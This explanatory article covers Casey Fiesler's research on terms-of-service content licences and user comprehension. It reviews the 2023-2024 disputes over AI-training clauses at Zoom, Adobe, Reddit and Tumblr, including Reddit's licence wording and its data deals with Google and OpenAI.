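# Casey Fiesler on Terms of Service and AI Training on User Content

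## Casey Fiesler and the licence clause in terms of service

Casey Fiesler is an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies terms of service, the contracts that companies set for using their websites and software. Few people read these contracts, but in 2023 and 2024 users of Zoom, Adobe, Reddit and Tumblr publicly objected to terms that allowed, or seemed to allow, AI training on user content. In AI training, a model learns patterns from a large body of data. User content is whatever people post, upload or say through a service, from comments to recorded calls. Much of the argument was about the content licence, the clause in which users keep ownership of their content but permit the company to use it in stated ways. Fiesler had studied such clauses since 2013.

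Fiesler earned a law degree from Vanderbilt University in 2009 and a doctorate in human-centred computing from Georgia Tech in 2015, the year she joined the Colorado faculty (Fiesler, 2024). She wrote her dissertation on copyright law in online creative communities and now holds an endowed professorship in information science. She also sits on the legal committee of the Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit behind the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. In an interview for AO3 News' *Five Things an OTW Volunteer Said* (2021), she said that she started there in 2009 and had recently helped revise the Archive's own terms of service, the kind of document she also studies.

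Fiesler teaches the public through op-eds, interviews and short videos. She posted her first TikTok in November 2020. Within a year, some of her videos drew audiences in the hundreds of thousands, and one on TikTok's algorithm reached 1.3 million, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *TikTok Ethics* (2022). On 4 August 2025 she officially launched an online AI ethics syllabus, which collects these videos by theme. Its table of contents, reposted in beSpacific's *AI Ethics with Professor Casey*, includes a section on intellectual property and data.

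### How using a site becomes permission

Reddit's user agreement is a useful example because its content licence is broad and explicitly mentions AI. Under the version that took effect on 16 September 2024, which Reddit (2024) reproduced in a report filed under a California law, people agree to the terms by accessing or using the site, and anyone who disagrees may not use it. Other services ask users to click a button instead.

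People still own what they post online. Copyright arises when a work is created, so it covers their blog posts, their photographs and perhaps even their tweets, as Fiesler, Lampe and Bruckman (2016) explain in *Reality and Perception of Copyright Terms of Service for Online Content Creation*. In a blog post about that paper, Fiesler (2015) wrote that a website therefore needs a licence from the owner to display the work. The law can imply this licence if the contract doesn't mention one, but most sites include it in their terms. In a single sentence of Reddit's terms, users retain any ownership rights they have and grant the company a licence. They also guarantee that they hold the rights they are granting, so they could be liable if a photograph they post belongs to someone else.

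Reddit may also revise the agreement by posting new terms with a new effective date. If it decides "in our sole discretion" that a change is material, it may also send an email or give some other notice, but it does not promise to. Users who continue after the effective date have agreed to the new terms, and the only way to refuse is to stop using the site. Adobe promises in its *General Terms of Use* (2025) to notify users of important changes, but those who refuse them must still stop using the software. LinkedIn (2024) agrees in its terms that changes cannot be retroactive, but it treats continued use as consent to later changes.

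US consumer protection law limits this power somewhat. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). In a passage quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024), the agency says it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using consumers' data for AI training and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The warning was aimed at concealment, so it protects users less when they are clearly told of a change they dislike.

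### The words of Reddit's licence

The core of the 2024 clause is a "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable license", followed by a list of permitted acts. The table gives each term's effect and a reason a hosting service might want it. Most of the reasons come from Adobe's terms or from a Reddit administrator's commentary on an older version of the clause, preserved in The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*. The reasons given for transferability, later formats and the waiver of credit are plausible, but neither company supplied them.

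| Wording | What it lets Reddit do | Why a host might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Use the content in any country | Readers may open the page from anywhere |
| Royalty-free | Use it without paying the user | The site shows ordinary posts without paying for them |
| Perpetual | Use it with no end date | Old discussions stay online without renewal |
| Irrevocable | Keep the licence when the user has second thoughts | A failed or slow deletion does not create legal liability |
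| Non-exclusive | Share the right to use the content; the user can still publish it elsewhere | Hosting requires no monopoly |
| Transferable | Hand the licence itself to another company | A buyer of the site can keep it running |
| Sublicensable | Give other companies permission to use the content | Delivery networks store copies close to readers |
| Copy, store, distribute, perform, display | Keep the content on servers, send it out, play it and show it | The site cannot function otherwise |
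| Modify, adapt, prepare derivative works | Change the content or build something new from it | Thumbnails and previews alter the original |
| Media "now known or later developed" | Use it in formats that did not exist when the user posted | Devices and apps change |
| Waiver of moral rights and attribution | Use it without crediting the author | Previews and excerpts may omit a name |

The need to host content explains some of these rows much better than others. Fiesler and colleagues analysed the terms of 30 websites in 2013 and checked them again in 2014. They described the rights to reproduce, distribute and display as technically necessary, and found them on 17, 18 and 20 of the sites respectively. Only seven sites had a perpetual licence and seven an irrevocable one, so sites could host other people's work without either.

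*LinkedIn Terms of Service* (Fiesler, 2014) ranked LinkedIn's older terms among the worst in the sample. They contained an irrevocable and perpetual licence that extended even to users' ideas. Under the revised terms, the licence ended when a user deleted the content or closed the account. LinkedIn also gave up the right to create derivative works, which in Fiesler's examples ranged from a change of font size to a published book of the "world's worst resumes". The new terms explained that "modify" referred to formatting.

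A limit on a licence's purpose can matter more than any single word in it. Adobe also takes rights to reproduce, distribute, create derivative works from and sublicense the content stored on its servers, but "solely for the purpose of operating" its products on the user's behalf. It gives a practical example of each right, such as compressing an image into a thumbnail. The same section bars Adobe and its sublicensees from using those rights to train generative AI unless the user specifically asks for it. Work submitted to the Adobe Stock marketplace falls under a separate agreement that does allow training.

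Reddit's clause has no such limit. It covers distribution and publication by any company, organisation or individual that partners with Reddit, which is hard to justify as a requirement of hosting. The law article *A Penny for Their Creations* argues that social media platforms often take licences well beyond what they reasonably need to operate.

Reddit then lists "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models" as an example of what the licence includes. In its California filing, Reddit described this as a new example of the licence's scope, which implies that the company thought it already had the permission. The agreement's rules of interpretation support that reading, at least on paper, because they define "include" as "include without limitation" and treat no list of examples as exhaustive, so deleting the AI sentence would probably not have narrowed the licence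 much.

### A photograph posted in 2015

Suppose a user uploaded a photograph in 2015 to a site with Reddit's older licence, the one the administrator commented on, which was in force on Reddit by January 2015 at the latest. The photograph has to be on the site itself, because Reddit's administrator explained that the licence did not cover a picture hosted on Imgur, an image-sharing site, and only linked from Reddit.

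The site needs only the licence's obvious terms to display the photograph. The right to "reproduce" it covers the copy on the server, the right to "publicly display" it covers showing it to visitors, and the right to prepare derivative works covers the thumbnail. Because the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, the site can do all this in every country without paying the photographer.

Nine years later, an AI developer asks the site for its archive. The older licence doesn't mention AI, but it is perpetual, so the permission has not expired. It covers use "in any medium and for any purpose, including commercial purposes", and the site may "authorize others to do so", which amounts to a right to grant sublicences. Copying the file into a training dataset is a form of reproduction. If the photographer objects, they still cannot revoke the licence.

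The administrator had said that Reddit needed the right to authorise others so that it could pass content through service providers, mainly the networks that cache pages near their readers. That was probably true, but the wording was not limited to that purpose, and the same words that allowed a caching service to hold a copy can be read to allow an AI developer to have one. A court might still ask whether someone posting in 2015 could have agreed to a use that hardly anyone had in mind.

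If the site later adopts Reddit's 2024 wording and the photographer keeps using the site, the photographer accepts the new terms, including the explicit sentence about AI. Those terms define the user's content as anything submitted through the account, with no cut-off date. But they also say the user grants the licence when creating or submitting the content, so it is debatable whether the new licence covers an old upload. A photographer who stopped using the site in 2016 accepted only the older version.

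Deleting the photograph should take it off the page, but it does not end the licence. Under the 2024 agreement, a user can terminate the contract by deleting their account and no longer using the service, but the section containing the licence survives termination. The photographer then depends on company policy. In May 2024 Reddit published rules for companies that sign data licensing deals, which give them access to users' content, usually for money. The rules bar those companies from using deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024).

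Such a rule can keep a deleted photograph out of the next training run, but it does little about a model already trained on the picture. Pixel Envy's blog post *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* points out that developers will not retrain their models every time somebody deletes a comment, and objects to any suggestion that deleted posts cannot end up in AI models. The photographer also cannot delete copies that other people have saved.

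### Ownership, permission and company practice

The photographer keeps ownership of the picture. Because the licence is non-exclusive, it doesn't prevent the photographer from selling prints or licensing the image to a magazine. The common complaint that a platform "owns" its users' posts is therefore usually wrong as a matter of contract. Users do give up exclusive control, according to UNSW's *Who owns the content on social media?* (2019). A person who owns a photograph may therefore have no contractual means of stopping a company from using it.

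Fiesler acknowledged that LinkedIn might never have exercised the broad rights in its old licence. She and her colleagues thought it unlikely that the company would publish a collection of bad resumes, but pointed out that users had given it the option. A company can therefore honestly deny using content in a particular way and still leave later management, or a buyer if the licence is transferable, with permission to do so. A broad licence in the terms is not evidence that the company has trained a model on any of the content.

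A service's statement about its practices carries more weight when it is in the contract. The Archive of Our Own followed its licence with a line explaining that "modifying and adapting" referred strictly to how a work is displayed, and Adobe put its promise about generative AI in the licence section. Adobe also prints friendly summaries beside its clauses, but warns that only the clauses are legally binding. It is less clear whether Reddit's rule on deleted posts is part of the contract. The rule is in the Public Content Policy, which the user agreement cites as a further description of AI training but does not expressly incorporate, although it does expressly incorporate the separate Content Policy on prohibited posts.

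Privacy policies add to the confusion. A privacy policy discloses how a company gathers, uses and shares information about its users, while the content licence covers the original work they contribute. For the photograph, the licence covers the image, and the privacy policy covers information such as the email address behind the account. The two overlap when the work itself is personal, such as a portrait or a post about an illness. Reddit's agreement also links them, because anyone who uses the site consents to the collection and use of information described in its Privacy Policy. Permission for AI training may appear in either document, and a promise about personal data in the privacy policy does not necessarily restrict the licence. The Federal Trade Commission's warning covered quiet amendments to both documents.

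## What users read and understand before they agree

The photographer in the example could have read the licence before uploading, but few people do. After analysing the terms of 30 websites, Fiesler, Lampe and Bruckman surveyed 410 people about the sites they used. Most answers about whether a site had the right to pass content on to another company were wrong.

### What people thought they had granted

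The researchers picked five popular sites in each of six categories: writing, music, art, video, social networking and other user-generated content. The sample ranged from Facebook and YouTube to small fan fiction archives. For each site, they recorded the type of licence, such as perpetual or worldwide, and the uses it allowed. The terms varied so much that someone who had carefully read YouTube's would still have known little about LinkedIn's. In a Georgia Tech release on the early results, Bruckman said that users were "giving away radically different rights" depending on where they uploaded their work.

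The terms were also hard to read. The researchers scored them with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a text requires. The average was 14.8, or about the second year of university. Scores ranged from 8.4 for The Otaku, an art site, to 19.8 for SoundCloud. The formula is crude because it does not measure whether readers know words such as "sublicensable". The average document had 3,851 words, and reading all the documents would take almost eight hours. Only five sites explained their licence in plain language.

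In May 2014, the researchers recruited Americans for the survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered questions about up to three sites they had used. The questions covered 11 common terms and avoided legal language. For example, participants said whether they could publish the same content elsewhere, and then whether they should be able to. The table shows how often participants were right about terms that a site actually had.

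| Term | Sites with the term | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Display the content | 20 | 93.4% |
| Non-exclusive | 20 | 88.3% |
| Royalty-free | 17 | 87.4% |
| Worldwide | 20 | 84.5% |
| Make backups | 3 | 78.2% |
| Use in advertising | 2 | 73.0% |
| Perpetual | 7 | 65.6% |
| Commercial use | 3 | 57.0% |
| Irrevocable | 7 | 46.6% |
| Modify or transform | 19 | 42.2% |
| Transfer or sublicense | 12 | 38.2% |

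Participants could answer only yes or no, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The overall accuracy of 69% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and much of it came from terms that people could infer from how a website works. Participants did worse than chance on the last three rows, where most assumed that a site could not keep the licence against their wishes, change their work or pass it to someone else. The terms allowed all three, and a data licensing deal depends on the last.

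The same three terms also received the lowest approval. Participants generally expected sites to have the terms they considered fair, which Fiesler and colleagues took as a sign that users trust sites to be reasonable. Social media was a partial exception, because participants were somewhat more likely to expect a social media site to have the right to transfer their content (42%, compared with 36% for other sites) but wanted social media sites to have less control.

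In 11% of cases, participants said they had read the site's terms. They answered correctly 69% of the time when they said they had read the terms and 66% when they said they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results for individual sites are less reliable. Accuracy was highest for the Archive of Our Own, at 85%, and lowest for AsianFanfics, at 45%, but only four participants answered questions about each. The participants were also all American, with an average age of 31.

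### How long people spend reading

The 11% figure is self-reported, and the researchers suspected that it was too high. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) measured reading directly. They asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. All the students then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. About 98% of the students missed clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take a user's first-born child as payment.

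The researchers ran a similar experiment in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that had expressed strong concern about online privacy in earlier surveys. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 78% skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent a median of 32 seconds on the terms of service, and 83% accepted them, although the terms now required users to give NameDrop a kidney. In the same survey, participants claimed they spent about 12 or 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks. If people overstate their reading this much, the true figure is probably lower than Fiesler's 11%.

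The evidence that people missed the kidney clause is weaker than the evidence from reading times. Only four participants mentioned the clause when asked to describe any concerns, but 83 rejected the terms, and some of them may have noticed it without mentioning it. Participants also thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than someone uploading ten years of photographs. Still, real visitors do not seem to read more. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of software companies in 2007 in which fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 users opened the terms.

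Skipping the terms also saves a lot of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated the time and money it would take for every American internet user to read, once a year, the privacy policy of each site they visited. They multiplied the number of users by the number of sites each person visits and the time a policy takes to read. A typical policy on a popular site had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read. At 1,462 sites a year, this came to 244 hours per person, or 40 minutes a day, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* Cranor, who studies privacy policies professionally, does not spend that much time on them, according to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure at a quarter of the average wage and working time at twice the wage, so the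 national cost would be about $781 billion a year.

The total depends heavily on how many sites a person visits. At McDonald and Cranor's lower bound of 119 sites a year, the same calculation gives about 20 hours. Neither figure includes time spent reading the terms of service, which contain the content licence.

### Who people blame

Many people nevertheless think users have only themselves to blame. In *We Are the Product* (2018), Fiesler and Hallinan studied 775 comments on 27 news articles about two data-sharing controversies. In August 2016, the messaging service WhatsApp announced that it would share account information with its owner, Facebook. In April 2017, the New York Times revealed that Unroll.me, a free service for managing email subscriptions, had taken data from receipts that Lyft emailed to customers and sold it to Uber, Lyft's competitor.

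Commenters disagreed about who was responsible for privacy. The somewhat more common view was that users should have known, either because the policy told them or because free services have to make money somehow. Commenters repeatedly used the phrase "you are the product". Others called this victim-blaming. One commenter argued that people can reasonably expect a free service to show them advertisements, but nobody has the time or knowledge to read the terms of everything they use. When some commenters recommended deleting WhatsApp, others replied that their friends organised everything there.

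Upset commenters tended to be the ones who were surprised. Those who already assumed companies sell data were mostly unconcerned, though Fiesler and Hallinan thought some of them had given up on privacy. Unroll.me's chief executive said the privacy policy had always disclosed the sale of anonymised data, but conceded that "we weren't explicit enough". The comments cannot show how common each view is among the public, because commenters are self-selected and 12 of the 27 articles were critical of the companies.

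Fiesler and Hallinan recommended that companies explain why they share data and who receives it, since making policies easier to read would probably not be enough. They recognized that a company might prefer not to explain, because people who learn of an unpopular practice may leave. But the commenters had very little trust in the platforms, and Fiesler and Hallinan thought companies could benefit in the long run from trying to earn more trust.

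### Rules against scraping

Terms of service also restrict what outsiders may do with user content. In *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020) examined these rules on 116 social media sites. They started with Wikipedia's list of 165 social networking sites and kept those that were still running, had terms of service and appeared in at least one academic paper. Reddit was not on the list, so the study left it out. They used the terms in force in November 2017.

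Of the 116 sites, 91 had some rule about collecting data. The researchers sorted the rules into four overlapping groups:

- 63 sites prohibited automated collection, usually with a list of tools such as bots, spiders and scrapers.
- 47 had a vague prohibition on collecting data, whatever the method.
- 24 required permission from the site or its users.
- 14 prohibited manual collection, which could include copying and pasting.

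Only four sites' rules mentioned why somebody might want the data, and none made an exception for academic research. FetLife, a social network, specifically prohibited research without its consent. Another 32 sites singled out personal information but often didn't make clear what this included.

Researchers at the time disagreed about whether collecting data against a site's terms was unethical. Fiesler and her co-authors argued that the terms could not settle this, because they mostly omit ethically important factors, such as the purpose of the research and the kind of data. Someone who breaks the terms to find out whether a platform discriminates against certain users may do more good than harm. Even if a site has no rule against collecting publicly visible photographs of faces, the people in them probably do not expect researchers to use the photographs in experiments on detecting sexual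 orientation.

One argument for always obeying the terms is that they establish what users can reasonably expect. Fiesler and colleagues replied that terms can hardly do this if most users have not read or understood them. The terms also reflect the company's wishes, which may differ from its users' wishes. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a health support site, discovered that a marketing firm was using a bot to collect its data and sent the firm a legal demand to stop. Users were alarmed to realise that the site was defending its ownership of the content rather than their privacy. The site's own business model included selling data to researchers, and many users had not understood that their data would leave the site.

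A ban on scraping does not keep users' posts on the platform, because the company can still sell access to them. Researchers still have to use their own judgement about whether scraping is ethical. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) provides a checklist to consider, but predicts that new norms and regulations will require coordination among many groups.

### From academic research to AI training

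Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed Twitter users about the use of tweets in research. They ran the survey through Mechanical Turk in July 2016 and analysed the answers of 268 people with public accounts. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. About 43% thought that researchers were not allowed to do so without the user's permission, although Twitter's privacy policy named universities among the recipients of public tweets.

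About 65% of respondents said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But if a researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree and 14% would refuse outright. Only 29% would opt out of all academic research if given the choice.

About 27% of respondents were uncomfortable with a study using one of their tweets, but nearly half were uncomfortable with one using their entire Twitter history. Around two-thirds objected if nobody told them, and 64% objected if the study used tweets they had deleted. Fiesler drew on the survey in *Together in Public*, an essay for general readers in How We Get To Next, where she criticised researchers who care only about whether data is public.

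The respondents may not be typical of Twitter users, and they answered hypothetical questions. Fiesler and Proferes left users with protected accounts out of the main analysis, and those users were less favourable to research. People who object strongly to being studied may also avoid surveys, though the researchers hoped to reduce this problem by recruiting people who were mainly looking for paid tasks.

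Neither this survey nor the other user studies described here included questions about AI training. Researchers had collected all the data by 2017, about five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results therefore can't show whether people are now more aware that companies can train models on their posts, or still as unaware of this as the Twitter users were of research.

How people would feel about commercial AI training is also hard to predict from the Twitter survey. In some respects training resembles the uses that bothered respondents least. Only 21% were uncomfortable with a study that analysed their tweet along with millions of others, and 17% with one in which a computer program analysed it without a human reading it. But a developer may also take a user's whole history without telling them, which many respondents disliked even for academic research. Several respondents favoured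 research use because they valued science, and a company could not count on the same goodwill. One would agree only if compensated, because it was "not fair to profit from MY ideas and offer me nothing".

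## Zoom, Adobe, Reddit and Tumblr: four disputes of 2023 and 2024

Zoom changed its online terms in March 2023, and few people seem to have noticed until August. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and the new terms mentioned AI.

### Zoom

In Zoom's terms, "customer content" was what people created on the service, such as the audio of a call or a chat transcript, and "service generated data" was information about how they used it, such as which features they chose and what part of the world they were in. Goldin (2023), in *FACT FOCUS*, a fact check for the Associated Press, explained that the terms let Zoom train AI on service generated data without asking for further consent.

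Clause 10.4 of Zoom's terms covered customer content. Under the version dated 27 July 2023, as quoted by the blog FunnyMonkey, Zoom could use this content as necessary to provide its services. It could also use the content for other purposes, including marketing, analytics, "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" and improving its other products. Like Reddit's licence, Zoom's was perpetual, transferable and sublicensable.

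The technology website Stack Diary reported the change on Sunday 6 August. Pixel Envy's *Zoom's Machine Learning Backlash* quotes a passage that starts with Zoom's rights over service generated data but concludes that Zoom could train AI on customer content with no opt-out. Clause 10.4 supported that conclusion much better than the wording about service generated data did.

One widely shared tweet, since deleted, warned that Zoom would train AI on "ALL your data", including private conversations. Other users worried about their online medical appointments. In The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023), Nathalie Maréchal of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked what would stop details of a confidential call from resurfacing later. Zoom's history added to the concern, as the company had settled Federal Trade Commission allegations that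 it misled users about the security of their meetings, according to Popular Science's *Zoom could be using your ‘content’ to train its AI*. However, many of the most sensitive calls may not have fallen under the disputed terms, because customers who buy directly from Zoom, including some in healthcare and education, have different contracts.

Zoom's chief operating officer was answering critics on the forum Hacker News by late Sunday. On Monday 7 August, the company published a blog post and added a sentence to the terms, promising not to train its AI models on audio, video or chat content "without your consent". The company said the AI wording referred to new optional features, such as automated meeting summaries. But the broad licence stayed in place, and the terms didn't define consent. David Brody, a digital civil rights lawyer, told The Record that consent could sometimes mean agreeing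 to the terms of service.

On 11 August, Zoom removed the condition. Zoom (2023) now said that it did not use customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar communications to train its own or anyone else's AI models. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) was relieved to see this "clearly stated", but still had questions about how Zoom and other platforms handle consent. In its promise, Zoom did not mention service generated data or say whether it had trained on calls before August, though the critics had produced no evidence that it had. By September 2024, Zoom's terms limited its use of customer content to a list of "Permitted Uses", according to Techrights' *Terms of Service (TOS) Under Scrutiny* (2024).

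Throughout the dispute, account owners and administrators decided whether to enable the AI features. Other people in the meeting received a notice and could stay or leave. The notice Goldin examined also included a warning that Zoom might use participants' data for AI training, so one person's decision could affect everyone on the call. After the edit of 11 August, that decision no longer covered training, but participants still had no separate way to refuse an AI summary.

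### Adobe

Adobe updated its terms in February 2024, but many users learned of this in June, when they had to accept the terms in a pop-up before they could continue using programs such as Photoshop. Crowley (2024) reports in *Adobe's shocking new rules* that the company had not announced the February change.

Two phrases caused most of the alarm. The first, quoted in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the fine print on your favorite services*, was that Adobe "may access" users' content "through both automated and manual methods". The second allowed Adobe to analyse content using "techniques such as machine learning". The content licence then in force covered "operating or improving" Adobe's products, and a company could plausibly describe training an image generator as an improvement.

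Users feared that Adobe would train AI on their published and unfinished work. Some had signed non-disclosure agreements with clients and worried that the terms gave Adobe access to material they had promised to keep secret, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). Few of these users could easily ignore the pop-up, since they needed the software for their jobs.

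Adobe responded with two blog posts saying that customers had misunderstood the changes, according to The Star's *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training* (2024). It denied training Firefly, its family of generative AI models, on customers' content, and said it had used licensed material, such as images from its Adobe Stock marketplace, and works whose copyright had expired. Adobe also said it often used machine learning to check projects for illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* (2024), Adobe executive Scott Belsky admitted on X that the wording was confusing.

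Adobe's denial addressed generative AI but not the other kinds of machine learning that the disputed wording covered. Some Photoshop features depend on analysing a user's work. Content-Aware Fill, for example, fills a gap in a picture using details from the rest of it. Adobe told users it would still analyse their content when they used such features, according to Streaming Media's *Adobe and Editors' Content*. The denial also did not cover people who sold their work through Adobe Stock. Adobe says it pays these contributors for using their work to train Firefly.

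On 18 June, Adobe added plain-English explanations to its terms. Thacker (2024) reported in *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* that the new terms also said Adobe does not "scan or review" files stored only on a user's own device. Consumer Reports' *Photoshop of Horrors* compared the old and new licence sections. Adobe had added promises not to train generative AI on users' content, sublicense it to anyone else for that purpose, or use it to promote itself.

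Adobe's 2025 terms keep the ban on generative AI training, except at a user's request, and no longer list "improving" among the licence's purposes. Adobe would therefore have to change the contract before training Firefly on a customer's stored photographs, whereas in early 2024 it might have argued that it already had permission.

### Reddit

Reddit users learned about AI training from news of a licensing deal. Reddit had said in April 2023 that it wanted AI developers to pay for its data. On 16 February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Reddit had reached a deal with "a large AI company", according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit signs AI content licensing deal with Google*. Reddit and Google announced their agreement on 22 February.

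Google gained access to Reddit's Data API, which lets software retrieve posts in an organised form. Google said openly that it would be able to "display, train on, and otherwise use" the content, according to Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*. The reported price was $60 million a year.

Reddit filed for its share offering the same day. It disclosed data licensing contracts signed in January 2024 and worth $203 million in total over two to three years, according to Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider*. The company expected at least $66.4 million from them in 2024. It had lost $90.8 million in 2023 on revenue of $804 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The expected licensing income was only about 8% of 2023 revenue, but almost three-quarters of that year's loss.

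OpenAI and Reddit announced a similar deal in May 2024 without disclosing a price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an 8.7% stake in Reddit. Fortune had valued that stake at up to about $435 million before Reddit's share offering.

Reddit did not need a new agreement with its users for either deal because its older licence already covered commercial use and let Reddit authorise other companies, as the example of the 2015 photograph showed. The sentence about AI training took effect only in September 2024, several months after both announcements. Someone who searched the user agreement for a mention of AI in February would have missed the older licence terms that already allowed the deals.

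Many users complained in Reddit threads. TechRadar's *Are you a Reddit user?* asked whether users deserved a share of the $60 million. It noted that they would at least get a better site search, which Reddit planned to improve with Google's AI tools.

In March 2024, a week before its shares began trading, Reddit disclosed that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff were conducting a non-public inquiry into its sale, licensing and sharing of user content for AI training. Reddit said it was not surprised by the agency's interest and did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC's warning from the previous month would not have fit Reddit's case well, because it concerned companies that quietly changed their terms, and Reddit could rely on wording that was already several years old.

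Reddit's later changes were the May rules for data buyers and the explicit sentence about AI in September. It did not narrow its licence or give users a setting to keep public posts out of the deals. It has also tried to earn more from its data. By September 2025, it was in early talks with Google about another agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Executives had suggested a price that would rise as Reddit became more important to AI answers, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

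### Tumblr

The Tumblr dispute began with a leak on 27 February 2024, five days after Reddit's announcement. 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users’ Data to Train AI Tools* reported that Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, was preparing to sell user data to OpenAI and Midjourney, an AI image company. Internal documents showed that Tumblr staff had compiled users' data for the sale, but not which data each company would receive.

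Automattic, like Reddit, could cite permissions that predated the AI boom. Older versions of Tumblr's terms let it make public posts available to selected third parties for syndication or analysis. Those terms did not mention AI training, and whether "analysis" includes it is debatable.

Indignity's *Are robots reading your old blog?* objected that people had published their work for others to read, before major commercial generative AI products existed. Artists had a particular reason to worry about Midjourney, because it makes pictures, as they do.

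Automattic published a statement, *Protecting User Choice*, on the day of the report. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI wants to devour a huge chunk of the internet*, the company said it would share only public content from blogs that had not opted out. It also said that, by default, it blocked the crawlers that major AI companies use to scrape websites. Dazed pointed out that nobody outside Automattic knew when the blocking had begun, and thought it very likely that OpenAI had already scraped Tumblr.

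Tumblr users could opt out by turning on "Prevent third-party sharing" for each blog. This was easy for people who still used Tumblr and had heard the news. But someone who had abandoned a blog in 2014 might not hear about it, and would have to recover the account to change the setting. Some owners may have died. Including every public blog by default therefore favoured Automattic most for blogs whose owners were least likely to object.

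The setting also had limited effect on data that had already left Tumblr. Automattic said it would tell its partners about new opt-outs and ask them to remove the content, but a request does not guarantee removal. The setting also cannot delete copies that a crawler collected earlier.

It is unclear whether Automattic completed either deal. The first report described sales that were still being prepared. A later 404 Media article mentioned Automattic's "new deals" with OpenAI and Midjourney, but that phrase does not establish that Automattic transferred any data. The same article described a separate paid feed of WordPress posts, which could include posts from sites hosted elsewhere if they used Jetpack, an Automattic plugin. That feed is not evidence that the Tumblr deals went ahead.

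### What Fiesler said

No public statement by Fiesler on any of the four disputes has turned up. Fiesler's *Press & Public Scholarship* lists more than a hundred articles that quote her or cover her research, but none about Zoom's or Adobe's AI terms or the Reddit and Tumblr deals. It does include articles on separate matters: Zoom's security in 2020, Tumblr's ban on adult content in 2018 and a controversy over AI research on Reddit in 2025.

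Fiesler also kept a list of professional news that covers the weeks when the Reddit and Tumblr stories broke, but it includes neither story. It does include a paper on the ethics of Reddit research, published the day before the Google announcement, and a December 2023 talk, "When Data is People", on research and AI uses of public data. The few videos in an early version of her syllabus, *AI Ethics w/ Professor Casey*, cover other subjects. She posts often on TikTok and Instagram, so she may have discussed one of the disputes there.

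A later panic over terms of service began in January 2026, when TikTok required its American users to accept new terms after a change of ownership. Screenshots of alarming passages spread quickly. Fiesler (2026), in *Fears about TikTok’s policy changes point to a deeper problem*, compared the documents with earlier versions, other apps' policies and TikTok's policies abroad. In the most widely shared examples, the language either had hardly changed or described common practices. For instance, a list of sensitive personal information that included immigration status alarmed users, but the same list had appeared in the August 2024 policy.

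If many users assume the worst, Fiesler wrote, "that's not a reading comprehension problem; it's a trust problem". She thought clearer policies would be a start, but rebuilding trust was probably more important.

Fiesler did not apply this argument to Zoom or Adobe, but her comparison of old and new wording is useful for both. Zoom's critics had found a real change, though five months late. Adobe's case was closer to TikTok's, since Bloomberg's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* described Adobe's update as routine. Distrust could explain why a routine update caused so much anger, but the wording was also broad enough to justify some suspicion.

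### Unused permission and content for sale

At Zoom and Adobe, users objected to permissions broader than what the companies said they were doing, so both companies could respond by narrowing the contract, and did so within about two weeks. Slack, Dropbox and WeTransfer have also had to explain or change clauses that seemed to allow AI training, according to The Week's *Why AI means it's more important than ever to check terms*. Meta paused its new AI training terms in November 2026, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026).

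Users had good reason to want more than a blog post. In Axios' *Terms-of-service land grab* (2023), the lawyer Mauricio Uribe warned that "reassurances can change on the fly" while the rights are already there. People outside a company also can't easily check what it trains its models on. But once Zoom put its first promise in the contract, John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Goldin that training on calls without consent would violate the terms and expose Zoom to litigation.

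Reddit acknowledged that it had sold access to user content, and Tumblr's owner did not deny preparing to do the same. Users objected mainly to the use itself, so explaining the licence more clearly would not have answered their main concern. Both companies offered limits on the sale. Reddit barred its buyers from using deleted posts, and Tumblr let users withhold their blogs.

Money may explain part of the difference. Zoom and Adobe sell their services to customers who can cancel, and neither said it needed calls or private projects for AI training, so they probably lost little by giving up the permission. If Reddit had narrowed its licence, it would have lost a new source of income just as it was asking investors to buy its shares.

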